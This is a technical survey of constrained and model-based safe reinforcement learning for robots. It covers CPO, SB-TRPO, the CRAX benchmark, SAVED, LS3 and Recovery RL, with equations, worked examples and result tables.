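A designer can try to reduce violations from a constraint-based method by tightening the cost limit, even to zero, or by supplying so much data that even rare violations appear often. Two large experiments without learned models test these options separately. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and trained for 20 million steps. Tomilin and colleagues kept the usual limit of 25 and trained for 500 million steps.

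### Constrained Policy Optimization

The zero-limit experiment grew out of a problem with CPO, a method that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed to keep every policy close to the limit during training, and not only the last one. A Lagrangian method builds up its multiplier over many updates. CPO instead treats each update as a small optimisation problem of its own:

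maximise the predicted gain in return

subject to: current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d

and: D(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within a distance δ of the current one form the trust region. CPO needs this restriction because its predictions rely on states that the current policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, where the predictions may be wrong. Solving the problem also yields a multiplier, which CPO computes from scratch at every update.

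When no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, changing the policy in the direction that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update cannot take the expected discounted cost above

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which one step under the new policy changes the expected future cost. For typical settings this guarantee is weak. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the values that Wagner and colleagues used for CPO, the bound works out at d + 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so under a zero limit the bound rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.07.

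The case for CPO therefore depends on its performance in practice. In the original tests, simulated robots ran in circles inside a boundary or gathered apples among bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region often exceeded it or overcorrected.

In all but one environment in those tests, Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost. This raised the cost before any violation, which smooths out a sparse cost, and it made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error. So CPO, the best-known trust-region method for constraints, was first tested mostly with a small predictive model. The settings that Wagner and colleagues list for CPO include no such model.

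### How recovery can get stuck

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which CPO never finds the best policy under a limit of zero violations. A robot stands at the door of a room and earns a reward for entering. Inside, one action causes a violation and another is safe. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action, so it collects the full reward without a violation.

Suppose the untrained robot enters half the time and, once inside, takes the unsafe action half the time, so its chance of a violation is 25%. It can lower that chance by entering less often or by acting more safely inside. Recovery steps never make it enter more often, because that would immediately raise the cost. The trust region, as Wagner and colleagues measure it, also keeps the probability of every action above zero. Some chance of a violation therefore always remains, and CPO never leaves recovery.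 As a result, the robot never enters more than half the time or earns more than half the available reward.

Their remedy, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), demands less of each update:

required reduction = β × (current cost − lowest cost within the trust region)

The safety bias β lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20 and the best policy within reach would lower it to 16, a β of 0.75 requires a reduction of 3 out of a possible 4. The update can use the rest of its permitted change to improve reward. In the room example, this means it can make the robot safer inside the room without keeping it out. When β is 1, the rule is the same as CPO, including the recovery step.

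Solving this problem exactly is numerically fragile for a neural network, so the practical algorithm computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 4, and the required reduction is 3. The mixture is then 80% cost step and 20% reward step, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.

Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version, with β below 1, converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost if there are finitely many states and actions. For the mixed version, they prove only that a small enough step lowers cost, and that it does not lower return if the cost step does not work against reward. Both proofs assume exact knowledge of quantities that the algorithm has to estimate from samples.

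### Results with the limit at zero

The experiment covered eight level 2 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium: six navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots, and two Velocity tasks with simulated hopping and swimming robots. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with eleven existing constrained methods, set the cost limit of each to zero, and trained every method five times with different random seeds. They assumed that training happens in a simulator where violations do no harm, so they evaluated only the final policies.

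The table gives safe reward (the average return with violating episodes counted as zero) and safety probability on four of the tasks. The rows with a limit of 15 are from a follow-up test.

| Method and cost limit | Point Goal | Point Push | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO, 0 | −0.01, 85% | −0.48, 84% | 10, 90% | 7.0, 67% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 0 | 1.3, 47% | −0.29, 59% | 7.5, 86% | 18, 57% |
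| CPO, 0 | −1.3, 86% | −1.2, 77% | 0.96, 99% | −3.8, 99% |
| SB-TRPO, no limit to set | 1.6, 68% | 0.33, 79% | 7.5, 99% | 48, 98% |
| RCPO, 15 | 1.0, 71% | 0.43, 60% | 9.4, 61% | 0.0, 0% |
| CPO, 15 | 0.29, 69% | 0.24, 61% | 8.3, 54% | 0.001, 0.1% |

On Point Goal, RCPO and CPO completed about 85% of episodes without a violation, but they did so by giving up the task. RCPO earned no reward, and CPO's negative score means the robot tended to finish farther from its targets. Videos of the trained policies show that CPO's Car robot also stayed away from the part of the floor with the goals and hazards, and that on Circle it shuffled back and forth near the centre. CPO had a negative safe reward on six of the eight tasks.

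This fits the room example, but the pattern does not hold on every task. On the Hopper Velocity task, CPO had no violations and a reward of 880, slightly more than SB-TRPO's 860. A robot that only has to keep below a speed limit can stay safe without avoiding anything, which may be why recovery did not lower the reward there.

The Lagrangian methods had a different problem, because the multiplier can only rise under a zero limit. Wagner and colleagues argue that the result therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. PPO-Lagrangian continued to favor reward on Point Goal and had violations in more than half its episodes, while RCPO learned an extremely conservative policy.

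SB-TRPO found a better compromise between reward and safety on most tasks. On Point Goal, its average return in episodes without violations was about 2.4 (the safe reward of 1.6 divided by the safety probability of 0.68), the same as its average over all episodes, so the robot was not staying safe simply by standing still. Although SB-TRPO is designed for constraints that must never be broken, it still broke them often. Its safety probability was at least 98% on three of the eight tasks and between 47% and 79% on the other five.

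Part of the advantage may come from tuning. Wagner and colleagues chose β after a light search between 0.6 and 0.9, but ran the other methods with a standard software library's default settings, changing only the limit. They also ran SB-TRPO without critics, using measured returns and costs directly. When they added critics and left β at 0.75, safe reward on Point Goal rose from 1.6 to 5.0 and safety probability fell from 68% to 51%. Raising β to 0.8 brought the figures back to 1.7 and 69%. Since this 0.05 increase moved safety probability by 18 points, the results suggest that a designer would have to choose β carefully, although Wagner and colleagues call the method robust to that choice.

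### A limit of 15, and the remaining gap

To test whether the zero limit was too harsh for the older methods, Wagner and colleagues retrained several of them with a limit of 15. The gap narrowed considerably on the navigation tasks. On Point Goal, RCPO scored 1.0 with 71% of episodes free of violations, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. CPO's scores also became positive.

On Swimmer Velocity, the same change led to violations in nearly every episode, because a cost limit of 15 lets the robot gain reward by breaking the speed limit for a few steps per episode. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires a cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the Velocity and Circle tasks. A designer could find a workable limit for each task by trial and error, but the limit would then be a tuning parameter and would no longer represent how much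 harm is acceptable.

No method came close to a 100% safety probability on Goal and Push. Wagner and colleagues partly blame sparse costs, because most updates contain little information about near misses. That is plausible, but violations were not rare in these runs. Each update used 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, and at a safety probability of 68% about six of those episodes would contain a violation. The robot therefore had examples of contact in almost every batch, but no signal that distinguished a near miss from passing a hazard at a safe distance. The predictor in the original CPO supplied that signal.

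The difficult tasks also differ from the easier ones because the hazards in Goal and Push move to new places every episode and the robot has to sense them, while a speed limit stays the same. The experiment does not separate the effect of this difference from that of sparse cost. The methods also may not have reached their best performance. When Wagner and colleagues extended training on Point Button by 125%, to 45 million steps, SB-TRPO was still improving in both return and cost.

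### CRAX: 500 million steps per run

Tomilin and colleagues removed the shortage of data with CRAX, a benchmark that runs the simulator and the learning algorithm together on a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of robots at once. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Four of them, Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity, resemble those in Safety-Gymnasium. In the four new tasks, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker avoids hazard zones, a six-legged spider walks with some of its feet off the ground, and a two-jointed arm reaches for targets without crossing marked areas.

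In several of these tasks, the cost is less sparse than in Safety-Gymnasium. It grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard or rises farther above the ceiling, so it distinguishes small violations from large ones.

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods, along with ordinary PPO, for 500 million steps on every combination of task and level, with ten seeds each. A method counts as safe on a combination if its average final cost is below 25. The safe method with the highest return wins that combination.

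| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty weight that grows while cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Trust-region update related to CPO's | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward steps and cost steps | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID control | Multiplier set by a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
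| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining cost allowance to the robot's observations | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 23 of the 24 combinations and exceeded it by 0.3 on the other. It was rarely the best method, and on the harder levels its cost was often well below the limit. On level 2 of Point Goal, it had a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

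The strict cutoff exaggerates some of the differences in the table. PID control exceeded the limit on five combinations, but never by more than 1.5. PPO-Lagrangian won on level 1 of Point Goal, one of its two wins, only because FOCOPS exceeded the limit by 0.1, a difference far too small to matter in practice. FOCOPS had the higher return, 37.2 against 34.3, with an average cost of 25.1.

Some wins also mean little. Ordinary PPO won twice, on tasks where its cost stayed below 25 without any constraint. P3O won the hardest version of the spider task with a return of 0.1. More data alone did not solve that task, where every method that walked had a cost at least four times the limit and the methods that met the limit barely moved.

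### Violations before the end of training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far cost exceeded the limit throughout training on the level 1 tasks, since final averages don't show this. P3O, which had the most wins, had the largest overshoot on every task except Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, even though its final policy was safe. PID control, which is designed to reduce overshoot, overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the limit.

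On Push and Circle, all the methods went noticeably over the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues, like Ray and colleagues, say this is because the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. A larger data budget doesn't change that. The measure is also lenient. It counts only cost above the limit of 25, so a robot that stayed exactly at the limit for all 500 million steps would score zero.

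### Learning from images

In the main experiments, the robots received a list of measurements, including the distances to nearby hazards. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the level 1 tasks with small camera images instead, using PPO and three of the constrained methods. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods learned anything useful. Since PPO has no safety constraint and also failed, the obstacle was learning the task itself rather than satisfying the constraint.

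Every method earned a lower return on Goal, Push and Circle with a camera on the robot than with measurements, and a lower return still with an external camera. No method learned to push the block with the external camera. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the safety limit, so they lost return without reliably becoming safer.

### Seeds and settings

Fast simulation let Tomilin and colleagues run each method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks, which most studies lack the compute to do, and check how precise the results would have been with fewer. They measured precision with the 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval extended about 90% of the average score in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. Further seeds helped less, and the hardest tasks still had intervals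 of around 30% at ten seeds because some runs failed to learn.

Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

The SB-TRPO study used five seeds, so some of its comparisons need caution. On Point Goal, safe reward was 1.6 for SB-TRPO (standard deviation 0.5 across seeds) and 1.3 for PPO-Lagrangian (standard deviation 1.1). This difference of 0.3 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.54. Safety probability was 68% for SB-TRPO and 47% for PPO-Lagrangian, a difference of about three times its standard error, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

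Ordinary training settings can matter more than the way a method handles cost. PPO's clip setting limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. In a three-seed test on Push, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25 to 81, with cost still at the cost limit. PID control and P3O improved to about the same level, and all three overtook FOCOPS, which has no clip and scored 50. FOCOPS had beaten them by a wide margin on this task in the main experiment, apparently because of their clip setting, which is unrelated to safety. Such a setting could easily skew a comparison between constraint-based and model-based methods too.

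### When simulated data is nearly free

In a speed test, CRAX reached about a million steps per second on two tasks and about 340,000 on the third. These speeds were between 25 and 180 times the best speed of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. The whole set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. A single PPO run of 500 million steps on the arm task took 13 minutes.

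At such speeds, needing less data is a much weaker reason to use a learned model. A method that needs a tenth of the data saves less than 12 minutes of simulation on the arm task, and training its model may take longer than that. In CRAX, SAC-Lagrangian is a roughly comparable case because it reuses stored steps. Given the same 500 million steps on four tasks, it performed about as well overall as PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary SAC ran at a third of the speed of PPO, so reusing old data can make training slower when new data is very quick to generate.

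Generating data quickly also makes rare violations easier to measure. At a million steps per second, the 2,500 episodes needed to measure a 1% violation rate take two and a half seconds. An algorithm could therefore collect very large batches before each adjustment of its multiplier. Whether this would let a constraint-based method reach a near-zero limit is still unknown, because Wagner and colleagues tested a strict limit with much less data, while Tomilin and colleagues had enough data but used looser limits. Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX results give some reason to doubt that it would, since tightening PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

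CRAX tested no model-based methods, which Tomilin and colleagues leave to future work. Its results therefore cannot show whether one would have reached the same returns with less data or performed better with images.

They also assume a fast simulator that includes the relevant dangers. The simulated arm acts 50 times a second, so a physical arm would need 116 days of continuous movement to collect 500 million steps. Even if it stayed exactly at the cost limit of 25 per 200-step episode, it would accumulate a total cost of 62.5 million.

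## SAVED: a learned model and demonstrations on a surgical robot

A method that trains directly on a physical robot has to learn from far less data than the 500 million steps of a CRAX run. SAVED, first released in 2019, was an early attempt to do this with a learned model. It starts from demonstrations of a task and lets the robot improve on them, but only through plans that end near states from which the robot has already completed the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues reported that SAVED could learn to control a da Vinci surgical robot in less than an hour.

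### The task signal and the safety test

SAVED's task cost is 1 for every step outside the goal region, so minimising the total means finishing as soon as possible. The designer doesn't have to define a measure of partial progress, which would be difficult for a task like tying a knot.

Safety is separate from this signal and depends on a test for forbidden states that a person supplies. In the experiments, entering a forbidden state ended the episode, as Thananjeyan (2022) explains in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on SAVED. An episode succeeded only if the robot reached the goal and stayed there until the end without a violation.

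Keeping the motion model separate from the supplied safety test helps when violations are rare. Suppose the demonstrations are 100 safe episodes of 50 steps each. A cost critic trained on these 5,000 steps would have only zero-cost examples. A motion model can be trained on all of them, and the supplied test then determines whether a predicted position is forbidden. But the predictions must be accurate near the forbidden region, where careful demonstrations may include very few steps.

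### Planning back to earlier successes

The idea of returning to earlier successes comes from control engineering. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) studies machines that repeat one task from the same starting point, such as a racing car on a track. The controller stores every state from each successful attempt in a "safe set". At each step it plans a short distance ahead, and the plan must end exactly on a stored state.

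Suppose a three-step plan ends on a state *s* from which the car reached the finish on an earlier attempt. After the car takes the first action, two steps of the plan remain. The controller can add the action the car took from *s* on that attempt, which makes a new three-step plan ending on the next stored state. A valid plan therefore exists at every step. Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that no attempt has a higher cost than the previous one.

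The proof requires a perfect model, because the car must be exactly where the plan predicted after each action. It also requires one successful attempt to start from, which for a racing car could be a very slow lap. SAVED uses the same strategy but learns its model from data, so it loses the guarantee, since a prediction error can leave the robot in a state with no valid plan.

### What SAVED learns

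SAVED's model of the robot's motion follows PETS, a planning method without safety constraints from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018). On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO to reach similar performance. Much of SAVED's data efficiency therefore probably comes from its model rather than its safety rules.

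The model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. The first is noise in the system itself, which remains however much data the robot collects. Each of the five networks captures this noise by predicting a bell curve for the next state instead of a single value. The second comes from a lack of data and shows up as disagreement between the networks. Chua and colleagues warn that a single network's noise estimate can take arbitrary values far from its training data, so one network would be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

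In SAVED, each simulated run uses one network from start to finish. If that network predicts that the arm drifts slightly to the left, the drift builds up over the run and may carry the arm into an obstacle. Switching networks at every step would let their errors partly cancel, which could hide the risk of a collision.

A second set of five networks, the value function, estimates how many more steps the robot will spend outside the goal after a plan ends. Training starts with the demonstrations, where the true number is known for every state, and continues with the robot's own experience. The demonstrations can be slow or clumsy, but they must satisfy the constraints. They might come from a person operating the robot remotely or from a simple hand-tuned controller.

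The last part is a density model, which replaces the exact safe set. A state counts as safe if it lies within a distance α of a stored state from a successful episode. When the robot succeeds again, SAVED adds the new states, so the safe region grows. It also removes old states, because the current policy may no longer be able to complete the task from them. The designer chooses α, and a small value keeps the robot close to the stored states, while a large one may include states from which it cannot complete the task.

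### One planning decision

At time *t*, SAVED looks for the sequence of actions u_t, …, u_{t+H−1} that solves this problem:

minimise E[C(x_t, u_t) + … + C(x_{t+H−1}, u_{t+H−1}) + V(x_{t+H})]

subject to: x_{k+1} ~ f(x_k, u_k) at each step *k* of the plan

and: ρ(x_{t+H}) > δ

and: P(x_t, …, x_{t+H} are all in X) ≥ β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x_t is the state at time *t*, and *H* is the number of steps in the plan.
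- *C* is the task cost, and *V* is the value function's estimate of the cost after the plan ends.
- *f* is the learned model, and "~" means that the next state is a random draw from its prediction.
- ρ is the density of earlier successes near a state. With δ at 0, as in the experiments, the final state only has to be within α of one of them.
- *X* is the set of allowed states, and β is the required probability of staying in it.

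SAVED estimates the expectation and the probability from simulated runs, and searches for a good sequence by the cross-entropy method. Suppose a robot arm has to move around an obstacle, with *H* at 5, β at 0.9 and 20 simulated runs for each candidate. The goal is more than five steps away, so every plan costs 5 before the value function's estimate. Four invented candidates might look like this:

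| Candidate plan | Runs that hit the obstacle | Runs that end near an earlier success | Estimated total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the corner of the obstacle | 4 | 20 | 5 + 9 = 14 | Rejected, since 20% of runs violate the constraint |
| Pass close to the obstacle | 2 | 20 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Allowed |
| Take a wide detour | 0 | 20 | 5 + 16 = 21 | Allowed |
| Try an unfamiliar route | 0 | 18 | 5 + 8 = 13 | Rejected, since two runs end outside the safe region |

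The unfamiliar route has the lowest estimated cost, but the value function has little data there, so its estimate of 8 may be badly wrong. SAVED rejects a plan if even one of the 20 runs ends outside the safe region, but allows up to two of them to hit the obstacle.

Of the four plans, the planner would choose the one that passes close to the obstacle, even though the detour had no collisions, because risk within the tolerance doesn't affect a plan's score. The robot then takes the first action and plans again, which gives it a chance to correct its course before a predicted collision.

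If each network generates four of the 20 runs, one network that always predicts a collision can be enough to rule out a plan, even when the other four predict none. However, a plan with a true collision risk of 20%, twice the tolerance, would still pass about 21% of the time by having at most two collisions in 20 runs. Since the planner compares many candidates and favors the quickest, it may choose a risky shortcut that passed by chance.

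### The experiments and their baselines

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested SAVED on six simulated tasks. In four of them, a moving point had to reach a circular goal despite drag and random disturbances. Three of these had obstacles, including one where the route to the goal ran through a channel. The other two tasks involved simulated robot arms. They also tested SAVED on the da Vinci surgical robot, which had to trace a figure of eight and tie a surgical knot.

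All methods started from the same demonstrations, and each had three training runs per task. They differed in how they handled the constraint:

| Method | Learned model | Treatment of forbidden states |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED | Yes | Rejects plans with too many simulated violations |
| SAVED without the safe set | Yes | Same as SAVED |
| PETSfD (PETS with demonstrations) | Yes | Same as SAVED |
| PETSfD Dense, with a hand-tuned progress signal | Yes | Same as SAVED |
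| SACfD (SAC with demonstrations) | No | Very large fixed cost for a violation |
| OEFD, which learns by trial and error while imitating the demonstrations | No | Very large fixed cost for a violation |
| Behaviour cloning, which only imitates | No | No separate treatment |

SAVED learned much faster than all the reinforcement learning baselines on two of the obstacle tasks. Thananjeyan reports that it also had better data efficiency, success rates and constraint satisfaction across all the domains. The model-free methods took so long to start performing the simulated tasks that Thananjeyan also reported their best results after 10,000 episodes.

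On the physical robot, SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 episodes, while the baselines succeeded in under 5%. That was an impressive result for learning on real hardware in 2019, but it is weak evidence about rare violations. Up to 12 of the 50 episodes failed, and a failure could mean either a violation or an unfinished task. Even with no violations, 50 episodes would be too few to establish a low violation rate.

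PETSfD is the most useful baseline for judging what SAVED adds. It used the same demonstrations, the same kind of model and the same veto on unsafe plans as SAVED, but had no value function or safe set. Thananjeyan gave it a planning horizon long enough to reach the goal, since shorter plans would all have had the same cost. Because both methods have the veto, SAVED's advantage over PETSfD must come from the value function and safe set or from the difference in horizon.

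The comparison with the model-free methods is less even. SAVED could apply the safety test to states its model predicted before the robot moved, whereas SACfD and OEFD learned that a state was forbidden only by entering it. They also had to learn the task from a signal that stays constant until the robot succeeds. Their low success rates may be due more to that signal than to how they handle safety.

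None of the baselines adjusted a Lagrange multiplier or restricted each update to meet a cost limit, although CPO and RCPO had both appeared by 2018. The SAVED experiments therefore can't show whether a learned model works better than those methods.

### New starting points and goals

SAVED assumes that the robot always starts from nearly the same place and has a fixed, known goal. *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) relaxes both assumptions. To reach new starting points, its controller plans a short excursion that leaves the safe set and returns to it. States near the end of the excursion can serve as starting points for later attempts. For a new goal, the controller reuses earlier paths that passed through it, up to the point where they reached it.

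They also extended the guarantees to systems with random disturbances. If the designer knows how the system behaves and the disturbances are bounded, the controller never violates a constraint, and the expected cost from any starting point never rises from one attempt to the next. But this requires plans that work for every possible disturbance, and finding them exactly is usually impractical. The version they tested on three simulated tasks used approximations, and it also did not have to learn its model.

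### From positions to camera images

SAVED's density model also limits it to simple states. The tasks had fewer than 17 state variables, and distances between states become much less informative when each state is an image. Checking a new state takes longer as the number of stored states grows. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems by compressing each camera image to 32 numbers and training a classifier to recognise states from which the robot was likely to succeed.

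The supplied safety test no longer works on predictions, because a predicted set of 32 numbers may not correspond to a real image. LS3 has to learn a second classifier for forbidden states instead, so in simulation it also received recordings of violations. On a navigation task, it started with 50 successful demonstrations and 50 episodes that included deliberate collisions.

Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with SACfD, which again used a fixed penalty, and with a version of LS3 that had no safe set. The table gives the share of training episodes that succeeded and the constraint violation rate, both averaged over ten training runs.

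| Task | SACfD: success, violations | LS3 without safe set: success, violations | LS3: success, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate around an obstacle | 0%, 0.6% | 81.8%, 1.9% | 98.8%, 0.5% |
| Reach around a forbidden zone with a two-link arm | 50.2%, 14.6% | 73.6%, 24.7% | 87.0%, 10.2% |
| Push three blocks without knocking them off a table | 42.5%, 3.3% | 36.6%, 12.2% | 64.8%, 10.7% |

The two versions of LS3 have the same model and veto, so comparing them shows the effect of the safe set. On the reaching task, the safe set cut violations by more than half. On the pushing task, it raised the success rate from 36.6% to 64.8%, but the difference in violations was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test on the pushing task, removing the veto increased violations. A stricter tolerance generally reduced them.

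LS3 had about three times as many violations as SACfD on the pushing task. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to SACfD's low success rate, which meant it spent less time near danger. That explains only part of the gap, because SACfD had about 8 violations for every 100 successes, while LS3 had about 17.

The safe set is also less strict in practice than in Rosolia and Borrelli's theory. When no candidate plan ends in a state that the classifier rates as safe enough, LS3 lowers the required rating by a fifth and searches again. On the pushing task, planning three steps ahead worked best. Errors in the model made longer plans worse, and one-step plans kept the robot too close to its earlier behaviour to improve much.

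Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to guide a cable around an obstacle using camera images. They supplied 420 successful demonstrations and 150 partly random episodes. Over three training runs, LS3 became more efficient than the demonstrator. SACfD, with or without a separate recovery policy, failed to learn the task and had more violations than LS3.

Wilcox and colleagues did not compare LS3 with a method that has an adjustable multiplier either. They cite RCPO as the source of their penalty, but they chose its size from five fixed values between 1 and 20. Larger penalties lowered task performance without significantly improving safety. The researchers suspect this is because a violation froze the robot for the rest of the episode, which already prevented it from reaching the goal. An adjustable multiplier might have made little difference for the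 same reason. In Safety-Gymnasium, by contrast, a robot can drive through a hazard and keep collecting reward, so avoiding hazards depends much more on the penalty.

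## Recovery RL: constrained and model-based methods in one set of experiments

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) made the closest early comparison of constrained and model-based methods in *Recovery RL*. Their method starts from recorded failures, whereas SAVED keeps a robot close to states from which it has already completed its task. Recovery RL trains one policy to do the task and a second to steer the robot out of danger, and a learned estimate of risk determines which one acts. They tested the second policy with and without a learned model, and compared both versions with five penalty-based methods, including RCPO.

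### A critic trained on staged violations

Training begins with recorded steps that include violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the robot at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, they guided a gripper towards its target and added noise to the controls when it got close, so it often knocked something over. The recordings don't have to show the task being learned, so data from other tasks in the same environment would also work. In the first version of the paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person could stage mild violations, such as gently tipping a glass over instead of shattering it.

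From these recordings, a safety critic learns to estimate the risk of taking action *a* in state *s*. Each update moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here *c* is 1 if state *s* violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the robot's next action and γ is a discount factor. A violation ends the episode, so the factor (1 − c) removes the future term and the target is exactly 1. In a safe state, the target is the discounted risk at the next step. This critic estimates a discounted probability, which stays between 0 and 1, while an ordinary cost critic may add up dozens of violations.

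To guard against underestimates, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher value. They keep training both copies on the actions the robot actually carries out while it learns its task.

### One decision with numbers

At each step the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if the estimated risk is at most a threshold ε, and otherwise takes an action from the recovery policy. In the maze task, γ was 0.5 and ε was 0.15. Suppose that the goal lies to the right, behind a wall:

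1. The task policy proposes moving right. The critic estimates the risk at 0.22.
2. Since 0.22 is above 0.15, the recovery policy takes over and chooses to move left.
3. The robot moves left without a violation. The critic estimates the risk of its next action at 0.06.
4. The critic's estimate for moving left shifts towards 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03.
5. The algorithm stores the step twice. The safety data contain the real action, left. The task data contain the proposed action, right, along with the reward and position that followed.

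The false label in step 5 is deliberate. It teaches the task policy that choosing right at this spot takes the robot away from the goal. In effect, the policy learns to act in a modified world where dangerous moves make the robot retreat. If the task data recorded "left", the policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might propose moving right forever.

The project page for *Recovery RL* shows how the task and recovery policies interact in the maze. Early in training, the task policy repeatedly drives the robot straight toward the goal and the recovery policy pulls it back from the wall, so the robot bounces back and forth. Later the robot reaches the goal with occasional interventions, and by the end it needs very few.

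The threshold of 0.15 applies to a discounted risk, so it does not correspond to a 15% chance of a collision. With γ at 0.5, a certain collision has a risk of 0.5 if it is one step away, 0.25 at two steps and 0.125 at three. The recovery policy therefore takes over only within two steps of a certain collision. In the other tasks, the chosen settings extend this to three to eight steps. If the only danger is a 30% chance of a collision at the next step, the risk with γ at 0.5 is also 0.15, so the robot may proceed. Like SAVED's chance constraint, the threshold applies to each decision and not to the whole episode.

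### Recovery with and without a learned model

The model-free recovery policy is a neural network that maps the state to one action. Training adjusts the network to lower the safety critic's estimate of that action's future risk, so the policy doesn't need to predict where the robot will end up.

The model-based version plans with PETS, as SAVED does, but scores each candidate plan by adding up the critic's risk estimates for the predicted states. Each search used 400 candidates and five rounds, and plans were 5 to 15 steps long. When the input is camera images, the model predicts compressed images, as in LS3.

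Thananjeyan and colleagues ran both versions on all six simulated tasks, but only the model-free one on the physical robot. In both versions, the task policy learns by model-free SAC, and the critic alone triggers recovery. The model-based version uses its model only to help choose recovery actions. The researchers also suggest using the model to predict whether the robot is about to enter a risky state, but they did not test this.

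### The five earlier methods

All the methods in the comparison trained their task policy with SAC. One ignored the constraint altogether, and the other five penalised risk or violations:

| Method | Treatment of danger | Pretrained safety critic |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | Weights the critic's risk estimate by an adjustable multiplier in the policy update | Yes |
| SQRL | Does the same, and redraws actions until one is below the risk threshold | Yes |
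| RSPO | Uses a multiplier that falls to zero on a fixed schedule | Yes |
| RCPO | Subtracts the risk estimate, times an adjustable multiplier, from the reward | Yes |
| Reward penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for a violation | No |

The original RCPO, by Tessler and colleagues, penalised the costs that the robot incurred and trained on fresh experience. In the Recovery RL experiments, the penalty comes from the safety critic, so it can begin several steps before a violation, and SAC can reuse old data. Both changes should help RCPO when violations are rare. It still needed careful tuning, and the best multiplier setting ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the simulated tasks.

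Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method, but they chose γ and ε to suit Recovery RL. They then gave the penalty-based methods with a safety critic the same values and tuned only their multipliers. This keeps the critics comparable but may favour Recovery RL slightly. The comparison also omits CPO and any method, such as SAVED, that plans the task itself with a learned model.

### The measure and the results

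The main measure divides successes by violations, both counted from the start of training on the task:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

A robot with 400 successes and 19 violations scores (400 + 1)/(19 + 1), or about 20. With 9 violations it would score about 40. The added 1s prevent division by zero, but they make the score change sharply with each violation when violations are very rare. With 400 successes, a first violation lowers the score from 401 to about 200. A robot with no violations also scores higher the longer it trains, even if it has stopped improving.

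By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as well on the physical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the scores for each task as curves and give numbers only for the overall range. The upper end of the simulation range is fragile, since they reported 2 to 80 times in the first version of the paper, from three runs per method instead of ten. In that version, they also reported 12 times on a different robot task.

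The table lists other data from the paper that help show where the method worked and how it failed: the recorded steps used for pretraining, and the share of later violations that happened with the recovery policy already in control.

| Task | Recorded steps (with violations) | Violations during recovery: model-free, model-based | Versions that clearly beat earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 (455) | Almost no violations | Both |
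| Navigation 2 | 8,000 (778) | Almost no violations | Both |
| Maze | 10,000 (1,163) | 83%, 86% | Both |
| Maze from images | 20,000 (3,466) | 72%, 58% | Both |
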